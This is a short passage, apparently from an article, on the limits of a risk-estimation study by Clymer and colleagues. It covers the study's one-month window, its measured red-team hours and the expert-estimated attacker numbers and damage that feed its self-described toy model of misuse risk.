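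A month would be too long for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave those to future work. They also call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The red team's hours are measured, but experts estimate the number of attackers, their persistence and the damage they could do. An error in any of these estimates could outweigh a careful measurement of the safeguards.
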